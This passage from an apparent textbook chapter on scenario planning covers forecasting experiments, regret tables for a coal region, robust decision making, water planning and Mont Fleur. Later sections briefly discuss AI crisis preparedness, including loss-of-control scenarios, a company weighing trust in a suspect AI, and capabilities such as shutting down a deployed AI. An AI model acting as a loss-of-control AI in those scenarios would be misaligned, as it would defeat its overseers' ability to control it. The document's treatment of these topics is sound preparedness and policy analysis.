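A changed decision is an improvement only if the judgement behind it is better, and testing that requires comparing forecasts with a right answer. Goodwin and colleagues ran an experiment that allowed this comparison. They asked 68 business students in Turkey to forecast the next week's demand for six phones and tablets, using graphs of the previous 20 weeks. One group saw only the graphs. The others also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, in either a mild or a strong version.

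The researchers had generated the graphs by adding random variation to a fixed level of 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125.

| What the students received | Students | Average error in units |
|---|---|---|
| Graph only | 23 | 16.9 |
| Graph and mild scenarios | 23 | 24.3 |
| Graph and strong scenarios | 22 | 23.4 |

A commercial forecasting program that used only the past figures had an average error of 10.7. People tend to give too much weight to the latest figure in a series, and the scenarios seem to have made this worse. Students had both a best-case and a worst-case scenario, but if demand had been high in the last week, the best case appeared to fit and they discounted the worst case. If demand had been low, they did the opposite.

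The scenarios did not reduce overconfidence either. To measure it, the researchers asked the students how sure they were that demand would be within 5 percent of their forecast, and calculated the standard deviation of demand that their answers implied. It was about 5 or 6 units with or without scenarios, while the true standard deviation was 12.5 for three of the products and 25 for the other three.

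The experiment was an unfavourable test of scenarios, because demand was random and no story could help predict it. A real scenario might mention a competitor's new factory, which would not show up in last month's sales. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often scenarios do harm, but they do show that giving people an optimistic and a pessimistic story doesn't guarantee that they will weigh both.

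Scenarios did better in the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies. In the project's first year, 2011–12, the organisers randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to think of new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for common biases.

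Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, scored forecasts on 85 questions about world politics. People with scenario training were more accurate than people with no training, and people with probability training were more accurate still. If the two courses worked equally well, a gap this large between them would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time.

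Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, reanalysed the same year, counting only people who had tried more than 30 questions. Among them, errors were 11 percent lower with scenario training and 10 percent lower with probability training than with no training, and the two courses did not differ significantly. Scenario training beat no training in both analyses, but how it compared with probability training depended on which people were counted.

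This is the best evidence that thinking in scenarios can make people more accurate. But the project tested scenarios together with safeguards. The course also warned forecasters against incoherent scenarios, predicting too much change, and giving competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent. Tetlock, who helped run the project, had seen experts make this last mistake in forecasts about Canada. The project's questions also stayed open for only about three months on average, and the forecasters did not spend a day in a workshop with one vivid story.

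### Why one group gains and another loses

A simple account fits most of these seemingly contradictory results. A story makes people consider something they had left out and also makes them believe in it more. Whether that improves their judgement depends on how far off it was at the start.

Suppose records from other coal regions show that the true chance of a sudden closure is 10 percent, and that hearing the story adds 6 percentage points to everyone's estimate. A group that started at 2 percent moves to 8, so its error shrinks from 8 points to 2. A group that started at 12 percent moves to 18, and its error grows from 2 points to 8. If p is the true chance, q the starting estimate and d the amount the story adds, the story helps only if

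d < 2(p − q).

Under this rule, a group that starts too low can still end up further off. A group that starts at 8 percent moves to 14, which doubles its error from 2 points to 4.

Shell's managers in 1972 were probably like the group at 2 percent, since most expected business as usual. Tetlock's foxes had already given some thought to odd futures for Canada, so the exercise pushed their estimates too high. The forecasters in Istanbul who heard nothing about Poland may have started with estimates that were too low. Similarly, most people's ranges are too narrow, so the wider ones that Schoemaker's students gave were probably an improvement, but widening a range that was already wide enough would have made it worse.

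Scenarios can raise or lower people's confidence in a figure, because one story gives them a reason to believe it while other stories remind them that it could be wrong. The first effect may have been stronger among Kuhn and Sniezek's students, and the second among Schoemaker's. At the port, the two could have cancelled out.

This account was proposed after the results were known, and it can explain almost any result if nobody knows how far off people were beforehand. A fair test would use events whose true frequency is known, measure each person's starting error, and then tell everyone the same story. If the account is right, the story should improve the estimates of people who started far too low and worsen the estimates of people who started near the truth.

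How much people know about the supposed event may also matter. In their long-range study, Tetlock and colleagues also asked forecasters to suppose that certain events had happened before 2022. Supposing that Iran had acquired nuclear weapons increased the specialists' advantage over the other forecasters, but supposing a nuclear war eliminated it. This may be because specialists know a lot about how governments react to a new nuclear power, while nobody has much experience of the world after a nuclear war.

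### When nobody can list the outcomes

Most of these experiments test whether stories distort people's probability estimates. Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett argue in *Conviction Narrative Theory* that this is the wrong standard for judging stories in many important decisions, which are made under radical uncertainty, when people cannot list all the outcomes or give them probabilities.

In standard decision theory, a burglar considering a break-in multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. If the chance of being caught is 20 percent, and the burglar values being caught at −8 and getting away at +3, the expected value is

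0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × 3 = 0.8.

The total is positive, so the burglar should go ahead. Johnson and colleagues ask where such numbers could come from in ordinary life. A mutating virus has no fixed death rate to learn in advance, and people choosing between two careers can't put self-expression and salary on one scale.

They propose that people use narratives instead. According to the theory, people adopt the explanation of the present that feels right, use it to imagine what would follow from each choice, and act on how they feel about the imagined result. For example, the head of a toaster company might see the company as complacent or as innovative, and would imagine a different result from starting to make blenders in each case. Narratives also help people stick to a decision and persuade others to join in.

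The last point matters for slow decisions. The coal region's council would have to pay for retraining through several elections before anyone knew whether it was needed. Councillors can explain to voters how a power station might close without warning, and a successor who understands the explanation has a reason to continue the programme. A programme justified only by an 8 percent probability would probably be dropped the first time the council had to cut its budget.

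But the theory mainly describes how people decide, and a common habit need not be a good one. The invasion of Poland also persuaded people in Istanbul because it came with an explanation that felt right. Commitment can cause problems too, because a council that believes firmly in its story may be slow to notice when the story is no longer true. Johnson and colleagues accept that probabilities work well for gambles with known odds, and that reasoning without numbers can create bias. In many decisions, the odds are only partly known. The council can't list every future, but it can learn from other regions how often coal stations have closed at short notice. It can reasonably use stories to explore what might happen and to explain its decisions, as long as it doesn't treat a story's persuasiveness as a measure of the odds.

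### Checks for a planning team

The coal region's planner can build four checks into the workshop. Researchers have tested some of them better than others.

**Estimate before and after.** Each member privately writes down the chance of every outcome before hearing any stories, and again at the end. Phadnis and colleagues used repeated questions to measure the effect of their scenarios, but they did not test whether people correct themselves when they see how far their estimates have moved. The check is still useful because the planner can ask what a member learned if, for example, their estimate of a sudden closure has risen from 10 to 35 percent. Learning when the supply contract ends would be a good reason to change the estimate. If the member can name only details the group made up, the old estimate was probably better.

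The planner gives half the group a single sentence, such as "The power stations close before 2040 with less than two years' notice", and the other half the full story, then asks everyone how likely the event is. If the people with the story give a higher probability, the plot has swayed them, or it has reminded them of a cause that the others missed. Tversky and Kahneman's experiments are good evidence that this comparison can reveal the plot's influence.

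The researchers also found ways to reduce the error. When they asked students what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent gave the combination the higher figure. That share fell to 31 percent when students first had to estimate how many men were over 55, to 25 percent when the question was about 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11 percent with both changes. The planner could ask her group to imagine 100 regions like this one and say in how many storage becomes cheap, in how many the stations close suddenly, and in how many both happen. The error will probably fall by less than it did with heart attacks, because the region's future is a much less familiar subject.

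Real regions are a better basis for scenarios than imagined ones. In the tournament's fourth year, Chang and colleagues found that forecasts were more accurate when people said they had based them on comparisons with similar cases. The forecasters chose their own reasons, so this is a correlation, but it agrees with earlier experiments on the value of such comparisons.

A group that has written about a sudden closure should also write the opposite story, the most convincing account it can give of the stations running until their planned date. Asking people why they might be wrong is an established technique for reducing bias, and Mellers and colleagues list it among the promising ones. But the students in Turkey were given opposite stories and did worse. The two findings don't directly conflict, because reading someone else's pair of scenarios is different from arguing against one's own view.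 Neither comes from a team that wrote both stories itself. The planner should at least make sure the group works hardest on the story that recent news seems to contradict, because people are likely to discount that one.

The Good Judgment Project's scenario training taught forecasters to make the probabilities sum to 100 percent. The training as a whole improved accuracy, but nobody can tell how much this rule contributed.

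Rescaling the chances so that they add up to 100 percent does not undo the effect of a story. Suppose the group gave its four futures chances of 40, 40, 10 and 10 percent before the workshop, and 45, 45, 35 and 33 percent afterwards. The new figures add up to 158 percent, the same total as for Canada. Dividing each by 1.58 restores the total to 100, but raises loose policy with cheap storage from its original 10 percent to 22. The group has more than doubled its estimate, perhaps without learning anything. It would do better to return to the first figures and require anyone who wants to raise the chance of one future to say which other future has become less likely, and why.

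## Testing policies against a set of scenarios

The coal region's council can compare policies before it has agreed on how likely each scenario is. It estimates how each policy would turn out in each scenario, then looks for one whose results it could accept in all of them. Practitioners call this method policy stress-testing or wind-tunnelling.

### The table of policies

Suppose the owner of the power stations offers the council a contract on when they will close. They could all close in 2030 or run until they wear out. The third option is a staged exit, in which one station closes every few years until 2040 and the council borrows money to put solar panels and batteries on each empty site.

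The planner scores the three policies in the two futures that passed the consistency check. In A, carbon policy is strict, storage is cheap and workers stay. In B, policy is loose, storage is expensive and workers leave. The scores, which are invented, combine jobs, population and the council's finances in 2060, and higher is better.

| Policy | Score in A | Score in B | Regret in A | Regret in B | Largest regret |
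|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing early | 9 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Keeping coal | 1 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Staged exit | 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Closing early does best in scenario A because the law would close the stations by 2034 anyway, and a region whose grid connections are already available attracts the first factories. In scenario B, closing early gives up more than 20 years of wages from stations that would have stayed profitable.

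The most cautious rule is to compare worst cases. The council finds each policy's lowest score and picks the policy whose lowest score is highest, which is the staged exit with 5. Under this rule, a single scenario in which every policy does badly can determine the result. If a national depression left every policy with a score of 0 or 1, that one-point difference would decide the choice, and the scores in scenarios A and B would have no effect.

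Regret is the gap between a policy's result in a scenario and the best result any available policy achieves there. The best score in A is 9, so the staged exit's regret there is 2. Its regret in B is the same, so its largest regret is 2, compared with 5 for closing early and 8 for keeping coal. Adding the depression would not change these largest regrets, because all the policies score about the same in it.

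To read the table by expected value, the council needs a probability p for A, with B taking the rest:

closing early: 9p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 7p

keeping coal: 1p + 7(1 − p) = 7 − 6p

staged exit: 7p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 2p

The staged exit comes out best if the probability of scenario A is between 25 and 60 percent, so a councillor who puts it at 30 percent and one who puts it at 55 percent can both vote for the staged exit.

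Regret and expected value both assume that a gap of two points means as much in A as in B. Scores that a group agreed on in an afternoon may not meet that assumption. Regret can also depend on a policy nobody chooses. Suppose someone proposes spending the region's whole budget on a battery factory, which would score 13 in A and 0 in B. The best score in A is now 13, so the staged exit's largest regret rises to 6, while closing early stays at 5 and the factory has 7. By this rule the council should switch from the staged exit to closing early because of a factory it won't build. The council should remove options it would never adopt before it calculates regrets.

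### The scenario that was missing

The case for the staged exit rests on a table with only two futures. The planner could add a third, C, in which policy is strict, storage is expensive and workers leave, a combination the consistency check had removed. In C, the law cuts the staged exit short and leaves the council in debt for batteries that lose money. Closing early does well in C because one of the old sites is empty when the government looks for somewhere to build a nuclear plant.

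| Policy | Score in C | Regret in C | Lowest score in A, B and C | Largest regret in A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing early | 6 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Keeping coal | 3 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Staged exit | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Early closure now has the smallest maximum regret, 5 against 6 for the staged exit, and the best worst case. If A and B are equally likely, the staged exit keeps the highest expected value only if the probability of C is below 1 in 13, about 8 percent.

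The policies were the same as before, so the answer depended on the choice of scenarios. An unsustainable combination of conditions may still last long enough to bankrupt a council. Planners should therefore test policies against more scenarios than they would write up as stories.

They can also look for scenarios that would change the answer. With only A and B in the table, the runner-up's largest regret is 5, so a third scenario can displace the staged exit as the best choice only if the staged exit's regret in that scenario is above 5. The planner can ask the group what would have to happen for the staged exit to do that badly. The obvious scenario to try next is loose policy with cheap storage, the other combination that the consistency check removed.

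### Robust decision making

A computer can search for such failures among far more futures than a workshop can discuss. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, built a method on this idea and called it robust decision making. They meant it for problems where people can't agree on the right model, on the probabilities or on how to value the outcomes. It works in rounds:

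1. The analysts and the people with a stake in the decision list the uncertainties, the available policies and the measures by which they will judge results. A model connects the three.
2. The computer runs a policy through hundreds to millions of futures, each with different assumptions.
3. The analysts look for the futures in which the policy does badly compared with the alternatives.
4. They change the policy to cope with those futures and test it again.

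The model has to show what follows from each set of assumptions but doesn't have to estimate which future is likely, so it can be useful even if its forecasts would be poor. But, as with World3, the runs can vary only what the model contains.

The goal is a robust policy, which Lempert and colleagues define as one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures. Such a policy may not be the best in any of them. The staged exit, for example, ranks second in both A and B.

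They tried the method on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century, with colleagues at RAND standing in for groups with different values. No fixed policy they tried was robust. They ended with a policy that sets a ten-year milestone for environmental performance and adjusts every year to reach it, as long as the cost stays within a limit. This policy did well under four different ways of valuing the results. The team then asked its colleagues to invent surprises, added these to the model and tested the policy again. It still failed in some futures, which the team described so that decision-makers could see the risks they would be taking. The exercise was a demonstration of the method, and the researchers did not use it to make recommendations about the environment.

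### Describing where a policy fails

A list of 500 failed runs is no use to a council, so later versions of the method add a step called scenario discovery. Analysts look for a short description that fits most of the failures and few of the successes, and use it as a scenario. This reverses the usual order, in which planners write the scenarios first and test policies afterwards.

A common tool is an algorithm known as PRIM. It starts with all the runs and cuts away a thin slice at a time, such as the runs with the cheapest storage, choosing each cut so that failures make up a larger share of what is left. Two measures show how good the resulting description is:

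coverage = failures that fit the description / all failures

density = failures that fit the description / all runs that fit the description

Suppose the staged exit fails in 200 of 1,000 runs. The description "a law closes coal power before 2035 and storage stays expensive" fits 180 runs, of which 150 are failures. Its coverage, the share of all failures that it fits, is 75 percent, and its density, the share of the runs it fits that are failures, is 83 percent. Without the part about storage, the description might fit 400 runs with 192 failures, which raises coverage to 96 percent but lowers density to 48 percent. High coverage matters most if an unexpected failure would be disastrous, and high density matters most if preparing for a false alarm is expensive.

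The result is a set of conditions that does not yet form a story. *Scenario storyline discovery for planning in multi-actor human-natural systems confronting change* (2025) argues that analysts usually define failure by one overall measure and so leave unused much of the information in the runs about how events unfold.

### Southern California's water plan

The Metropolitan Water District sells water to 26 agencies that serve about 19 million people in Southern California. It pipes in much of this water from Northern California and the Colorado River. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* describes a test of the district's 2015 plan for meeting demand. The test finished in early 2020.

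The analysts combined 101 climates, four projections of population and water use, three assumptions about groundwater and two sets of rules for pumping water out of the delta near San Francisco. They ran each combination with and without WaterFix, a project to take water from the Sacramento River north of that delta. This gave 101 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 4,848 futures. They counted the plan as failing in a future if, before 2035, the chance of a shortage above 10,000 acre-feet (about 12 million cubic metres) in a given year exceeded 10 percent.

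The detailed analysis covered the 2,424 futures with WaterFix. The plan failed in 565 of them, or 23 percent, and the analysts found three scenarios that describe where:

- Population and water use grow fast. The plan fails in 58 percent of these futures and survives in those where all the source regions get wetter.
- Growth is moderate, local rainfall falls by more than 1.7 percent by 2050, and local temperatures rise by more than about 2.5°F (1.4°C). The plan fails in 65 percent of these futures unless another source region gets much wetter.
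- Growth is slow, but rainfall drops by more than 22 percent locally and by more than about 12 percent in the region that supplies water from Northern California.

The percentages in the first two scenarios are densities. RAND doesn't give the coverage, but readers can estimate it. Each population projection appears in a quarter of the futures, so fast growth accounts for about 350 failures, or 62 percent of the total. The second scenario describes more than half of the remaining failures, so the two together cover over 80 percent, which is a good result for two short descriptions. The second is more useful to the district, because its planners thought moderate growth more likely and would not have guessed that such a small fall in rainfall could cause failure.

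The 23 percent is a share of runs, not the chance that the plan will fail. Fast growth counts as much as slow growth in that figure because the analysts gave each projection the same number of runs. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, which studies users of the Colorado River, warns that such choices can affect which policies look most robust. Assuming that uncertain factors vary independently can have the same effect. Robust decision making depends less on probabilities than a forecast does, but the analysts' choice of futures can act as an unstated set of weights.

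The results also depended on WaterFix, without which the plan failed in many more futures. The state has since withdrawn the project's permit application, and a different proposal has replaced WaterFix. The analysts were right to include futures without the project, but they described the failures in detail only for futures that included it.

### Signposts and triggers

Once the council knows the conditions under which a policy fails, it can watch signposts, which are events or measurements that show whether the region is approaching those conditions. A trigger is the signpost value at which an agreed action begins.

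A signpost must be observable, so that even councillors who dislike the answer will agree on whether it has been reached. "Growing support for climate action" fails this test, but "the government publishes a bill with a closing date" passes. A signpost must also come early enough to act on. The owner's announcement that the power stations will close is clear, but in the sudden-closure scenario it comes less than two years ahead, which is too late if retraining takes three years. Finally, somebody must already have agreed to do something specific when the signpost reaches its trigger, or the council will use up the warning time debating its response.

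As a warning sign of sudden closure, the council could watch the share of the country's electricity that comes from stored solar power. On the planner's S-shaped curve, the share passes 5 percent in 2033, five years before the stations close. The council could decide now that once official statistics show 5 percent, the treasurer will have three months to release the $2 million needed to prepare retraining.

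Earlier signposts tend to give more false alarms. Whether that matters depends on how much harm acting on a false alarm would do. By the treasurer's figures, retraining would pay for itself even if its trigger were wrong nine times out of ten. A trigger for shrinking the hospital would have to be much more reliable, because the council can't easily rehire doctors who have left.

The Californian study shows that a signpost can take a long time to become clear. RAND compared trends in temperature and rainfall over the past 40 years with the thresholds of its second scenario and found that they fitted the scenario. But if the next ten years in Southern California were as wet as the 1990s, the trend there would fit less well. The analysts did not say at what point the district should start building. They did find that if demand grew slowly, the present rainfall trend in Northern California would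 stay outside the range in which the plan fails. The district could therefore protect itself by holding down demand as well as by monitoring the weather.

A study of the Colorado River, which the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states finished in 2012, went further by putting triggers into the model. In each simulated year, the model checked the levels of two large reservoirs and the river's flow over the past five years. If they were below set values, it started the next project on a list. In follow-up simulations, triggers that started projects sooner left fewer futures with shortages but cost more.

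Real managers may ignore a trigger or argue about whether it has been reached. Several AI companies have promised to take extra safety measures once their models show certain dangerous abilities. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that the companies' thresholds differ and that outsiders can't reliably confirm when a model has crossed one. They add that the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy made any slowdown depend on rivals taking measures that Anthropic can verify. A council has a similar problem, because its future members can vote to ignore a trigger that the present members adopted.

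### Testing rules without a model

Many policies have no model to run them through, but people can still test them by hand against a few scenarios. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI strategy, estimates that people can reason through every combination of at most about four to six uncertain factors. It cites Hua and Belfield's study of European competition law, which had 486 possible combinations of factors. They assessed the law against each factor separately instead of against every combination.

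This shortcut can miss a failure that occurs only when two conditions are combined. The staged exit copes with strict policy in A and with expensive storage in B, but scores 0 in C, which has both. A planner who can't test every combination should at least test the pairs of conditions that seem most likely to make each other worse.

*Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) tested 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia against 15 scenarios about AI, to find the point at which written rules stop working. The scenarios came in five groups of three. In each group, AI first helps a person with a task, then does it on the person's behalf, and finally acts alone. One group starts with AI helping to draft an essay and ends with AI completing a whole semester's assessments.

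For each of the 75 pairs of a university and a scenario, Poudyal checked whether the university's documents showed who would decide, by what criteria and procedure, and how someone could appeal. The documents gave a complete route to a decision in 16 of the 25 cases where AI only helped, 4 of the 25 where it acted for someone, and none of the 25 where it acted alone. They usually named somebody responsible but didn't give that person enough criteria or procedure to decide.

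The scoring was strict, since a case failed if even one link was missing, and Poudyal did all of it without a second reader. It also assessed only documents, and a sensible dean might handle a case that the rules don't cover. But the drop from 16 to 0 would probably still appear under more lenient scoring, and it shows the universities which rules to write next.

### Scenario scrutiny

In 2025 the AI Futures Project proposed a test called scenario scrutiny, which starts from the policy. The policy's supporters try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. If they can't, something is probably wrong with the policy. The group distinguishes this way of testing and improving one plan from scenario planning, which explores many futures.

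Writing the story can show that a proposal has little content. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational development" of advanced AI has to decide who would vote on what. It can also show that a proposal stops too soon. Those who want their country to win a race to advanced AI have to write what it does with its lead in the following year. Other proposals work but miss the main problem. The group's example is a law that makes AI companies liable for harm. In the story of *AI 2027*, such a law would do little when a company must choose between trusting a suspect AI and losing its lead to China. The group accepts that the law might work well against other dangers, such as criminals misusing AI.

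This test reveals a problem with the coal region's retraining programme. In the path to 2060, the stations close in 2038 and the first new factory opens in 2046. Any account of how retraining helps must explain where people work during those eight years. If they move to another city, the programme has helped the miners but not the region. To keep them, the council also needs an employer by about 2040, perhaps on the land around the stations. The treasurer assumed there would be such an employer when estimating $40 million in savings.

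Passing the test proves little, because a skilled writer can invent a story in which almost any policy succeeds. The AI Futures Project compares the test to asking a construction firm for blueprints, which a client should require but which aren't enough to win the contract. For a modest policy, it suggests asking how likely the favorable story is and how far the writer had to depart from the expected course of events to reach it. Failing the test is more informative, though it may only mean that the writer lacked imagination. Robust decision making instead looks for futures in which a policy fails. A council could use scrutiny first to reject proposals that have no good story, then run the rest through its table.

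### Planning for what a government must be able to do

Britain's national risk register ranked an influenza pandemic as the top risk from 2008 to 2020. The pandemic that came was caused by a coronavirus that people could spread without symptoms, and the preparations failed. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that governments should build capabilities that are useful in many crises instead of planning for the most likely one. Defence and emergency planners already do this and call it capability-based planning. Mengesha and colleagues applied it to AI in August 2026.

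One group of researchers wrote scenarios for four kinds of crisis: loss of control over an AI, and the use of AI in a seizure of power, a biological attack or a cyberattack. For each kind, they chose three yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit every combination of answers. They also listed 65 capabilities a government might need, each combining an action and a target, such as cutting off an AI's computing power. For each pair of a capability and a scenario, raters judge whether the crisis calls for the capability, whether a government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rate how much it would help and how much harm it would do. A government can then choose capabilities by whatever rule it prefers, such as picking those that help in many scenarios without serious side effects.

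The pilot covered all four kinds of crisis but only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and no more than two people rated each one. All but one of the 13 generally needed preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once, so a government with 11 might still fail. The ability to mobilise institutions and the ability to act jointly with other countries came near the top under most ranking rules, but not under one that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for shutting down an AI already in use.

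If most rules do lead to the same ranking, a government could start work before it has agreed on its attitude to risk. The researchers treat their own ranking as tentative because it rests on so few ratings. It also depends on their choice of scenarios, as the council's decision did. They describe an American list of emergency capabilities that leaned towards terrorism because 12 of the 15 national scenarios behind it were about terrorism. Their method deliberately sets no triggers, so a government using it would know which capabilities it lacked but would still have to decide when to pay for them.

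## Using scenarios to start a governance discussion

The coal region's council can vote on retraining, the hospital and the land around the power stations, but how the region gets through a sudden closure also depends on the national government, the owner of the stations and the grid company. These parties want different things and may not be ready to negotiate, but scenarios can get them talking.

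Scenarios give participants a shared vocabulary. If everyone has read the story of the 2038 closure, a union official can object that a budget "leaves us open to another 2038", and the others know that this means a closure with little notice and no money set aside.

People can also discuss a bad outcome without accepting blame for it. In a negotiation, an owner who talks about closing early weakens the company's position, and a union official who does so may lose the next election. In a scenario, both can discuss what would happen if storage became cheap, because doing so doesn't commit them to anything.

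Because the events in a story have dates, the group can also work out who would have to decide what, and by when. For the closure of 2038, the list might look like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | Latest useful date |
|---|---|---|
| Apply for a grid connection for a factory that opens in 2040 | The owner of the land | 2027 |
| Begin retraining, which takes three years | The council | 2035 |
| Tell the council that the stations are losing money | The owner of the stations | 2036 |
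| Pay to keep the stations in reserve | The national government | 2037 |

The council makes only one of these decisions, and the earliest is almost due. The organiser should therefore invite the landowner and the grid company, although people wouldn't think of either as a political player.

### Mont Fleur

The best-known attempt to use scenarios among political opponents took place in South Africa. In February 1990 the white minority government released Nelson Mandela from prison and legalised his party, the African National Congress (ANC), along with other banned organisations. The first elections open to all races followed in April 1994. Between those dates, South Africans set up dozens of forums on subjects such as housing, education and the constitution, and one of them used scenarios.

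The Mont Fleur project began in mid-1991, when the economist Pieter le Roux of the University of the Western Cape was asked to organise yet another conference on South Africa's economic future and wanted to try something different. With the political scientist Vincent Maphai, and after consulting members of the ANC and the rival Pan Africanist Congress (PAC), he put together a team of 22. The fullest account is Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (1992), which combines the team's report with a later introduction by Adam Kahane, the Shell planner who led the workshops.

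The team included Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni from the ANC's economic planning department, a PAC economist, a trade union leader, a senior manager from the Chamber of Mines, and Christo Wiese, a retail executive who sat on the president's economic council. They took part as individuals, not as delegates. The Swiss Development Agency and a German foundation, the Friedrich Ebert Stiftung, paid for the project.

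The team met for three days at a time in September 1991, November 1991 and March 1992, at the Mont Fleur conference centre near Stellenbosch. Members first agreed on what was wrong with the country, then proposed 30 stories about the next ten years. They could attack a story for being implausible or inconsistent, but not for being unwelcome. One story, in which the Chinese army helped to liberate South Africa, failed this test. An ANC member proposed "The Chilean Option", in which growth comes through repression, a play on the party's promise of growth through redistribution. Kahane thinks the discussion that followed could not have taken place in a normal debate within a left-wing party.

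By the end of the second meeting, the team had cut the nine remaining stories to four. The four differ in their answers to three questions, asked in order: Will the negotiations produce a settlement? Will the transition be quick and decisive? Will the new government's policies be sustainable?

- **Ostrich.** The negotiations fail, and the government forms an alliance with moderates that the liberation movements reject. Resistance and repression drive away money and skilled people, until the parties probably return to the table in a worse position.
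- **Lame Duck.** The parties agree on a long transition, with minority vetoes and clauses that phase out the old system slowly. The coalition decides little, and investors hold back because they don't know what will come after it.
- **Icarus.** A popular elected government tries to make up for the past at once. Heavy spending brings spectacular growth for a year or two, then inflation and collapse, and the poor end up worse off than before.
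- **Flight of the Flamingos.** A decisive settlement leads to careful budgets and well-targeted social spending. Growth starts slowly but averages almost 5 percent a year, and the incomes of the poor rise faster than those of the rich.

Several of the stories were uncomfortable for powerful groups. Parts of the government and of business hoped to make a deal with their allies instead of their opponents, but in Ostrich such a deal did not last. Icarus challenged the left, and the team that wrote it included some of the left's most influential economists. Team members disagreed about what Flamingos would lead to. Some expected a more socialist programme, and others a freer market.

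The team launched the scenarios publicly in August 1992. According to the University of the Western Cape's *Future options for SA to go public* (1992), the press launch was to take place at Jan Smuts airport in Johannesburg. The material included a 14-page newspaper supplement and a 30-minute video with cartoons. Team members also presented the scenarios to more than 50 groups, including the national executives of the ANC and PAC, the governing National Party, companies, trade unions and community organisations. The team dissolved at the end of the year.

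### What Mont Fleur changed

Kahane makes fairly modest claims for the project. He writes that it did not resolve the crisis but, together with other forums, helped create a common vocabulary. For example, a preacher urged a congregation to be flamingos, and someone on a rural radio phone-in worried about a lame duck. After President F. W. de Klerk heard about the team's work, the press quoted him as saying, "I am not an Ostrich." Kahane also reports that at least one party reconsidered its approach to the constitutional talks, and that the government elected in 1994 was surprisingly careful with money. Daily Maverick, a South African news site, later wrote that the Flamingos scenario had anticipated this "with some accuracy".

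There is reasonable evidence that the scenarios gave people a vocabulary, since people outside the team used the names in public, but much weaker evidence that they affected policy. The evidence on policy comes mainly from the man who led the workshops, writing for a consultancy that specialised in scenarios. He doesn't name the party that he says changed its approach, or say what it changed. De Klerk's remark shows that he knew the story, but he had favoured negotiating since 1990.

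The most interesting possibility is that Mont Fleur influenced the budget. Manuel became finance minister in 1996 and Mboweni became governor of the central bank in 1999, so two people who had helped to write the Icarus scenario were later in a position to prevent it. But they may have already held cautious views on spending when they joined the team, or formed them later in office, when lenders were watching the country's debts. Other scenarios could also have influenced policy. *Scenarios of change in South Africa* describes how Clem Sunter, an executive at the mining company Anglo American, popularized the choice between a "High Road" and a "Low Road" from 1986 and presented it to ANC leaders before the settlement. Banks and insurers sponsored other sets of scenarios in the early 1990s. To isolate the effect of Mont Fleur, a historian would need evidence such as ANC policy drafts from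 before and after the workshops, with the team's reasoning appearing only in the later ones.

### Briefings and workshops

The simplest format is a briefing, in which the organiser presents the scenarios and takes questions. It costs little and suits ministers who can spare only an hour, but the audience remains passive. To involve the audience, the organiser can end with a task. For example, GO-Science, the British government's science office, suggests that officials ask of each of its AI scenarios, "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?"

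In a workshop, participants apply the scenarios to their own decisions. GO-Science recommended three exercises with its first set of scenarios, from 2023. Participants can agree on the future they want and work backwards to a plan, test a policy in each scenario, or check whether a plan would still work after a sudden shock. The scenarios contain no new British policies, so participants can add their own. An employment department could test a retraining subsidy in the scenario where AI disrupts the workforce, then check whether it would waste money in the one where AI disappoints.

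Kahane lists conditions for a workshop among opponents. Leaders must be ready to talk, and the organisers must have a reputation for favouring the discussion over any particular result. The workshop should stay separate from formal negotiations, because people stop speculating once they can be held to what they say. The coal region's council would not have the right reputation to run the workshop, since everyone knows it wants money from the government. A university or a respected retired judge would make a better host.

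Scenario workshops are harder to run when participants know very different amounts about the subject. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a comparison of ways to think about AI's future, Avin (2024) warns that workshops take a lot of experts' time and that organisers must invest heavily in teaching everyone else. In the coal region, residents might need to spend a morning learning how electricity prices work before they could challenge the owner's engineers.

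It is unclear how much these exercises have influenced British policy. GO-Science wrote in June 2026 that departments across government had used the first set of scenarios to stress-test policies and that the set was in regular demand, but it doesn't name a policy that changed as a result. It now wants every department to use the updated set as a shared baseline. Departments then wouldn't have to invent their own scenarios, and their plans would be easier to compare, but anything the shared scenarios leave out could be missing from every department's plans.

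### Asking the public

GO-Science also commissioned a research company, Thinks, to discuss the first set of scenarios with members of the public. Thinks asked how plausible people found each one, what worried them most and what might lead to a better future. Participants agreed that safety mattered more than how capable AI becomes. They thought government and regulators were responsible for making sure AI is used safely and for protecting jobs. They also found risks easier to imagine than opportunities.

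The last finding may partly reflect the scenarios participants read, none of which was largely benign. People who have just discussed five difficult futures will find it easier to describe what could go wrong. A set written to test policies is therefore a poor basis for measuring public hopes, unless the organiser adds a good future in equal detail. GO-Science acknowledged that the exercise was smaller and quicker than it would have liked, and the experts it consulted wanted a large public dialogue before the government designed its rules.

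Organisers can also check how much people's views depend on what they know. Avin describes a Royal Society study of machine learning that compared an ordinary poll with the views of groups that had talked to experts at length. If the two differ a lot, the poll mostly measures first impressions.

### Role-play and Intelligence Rising

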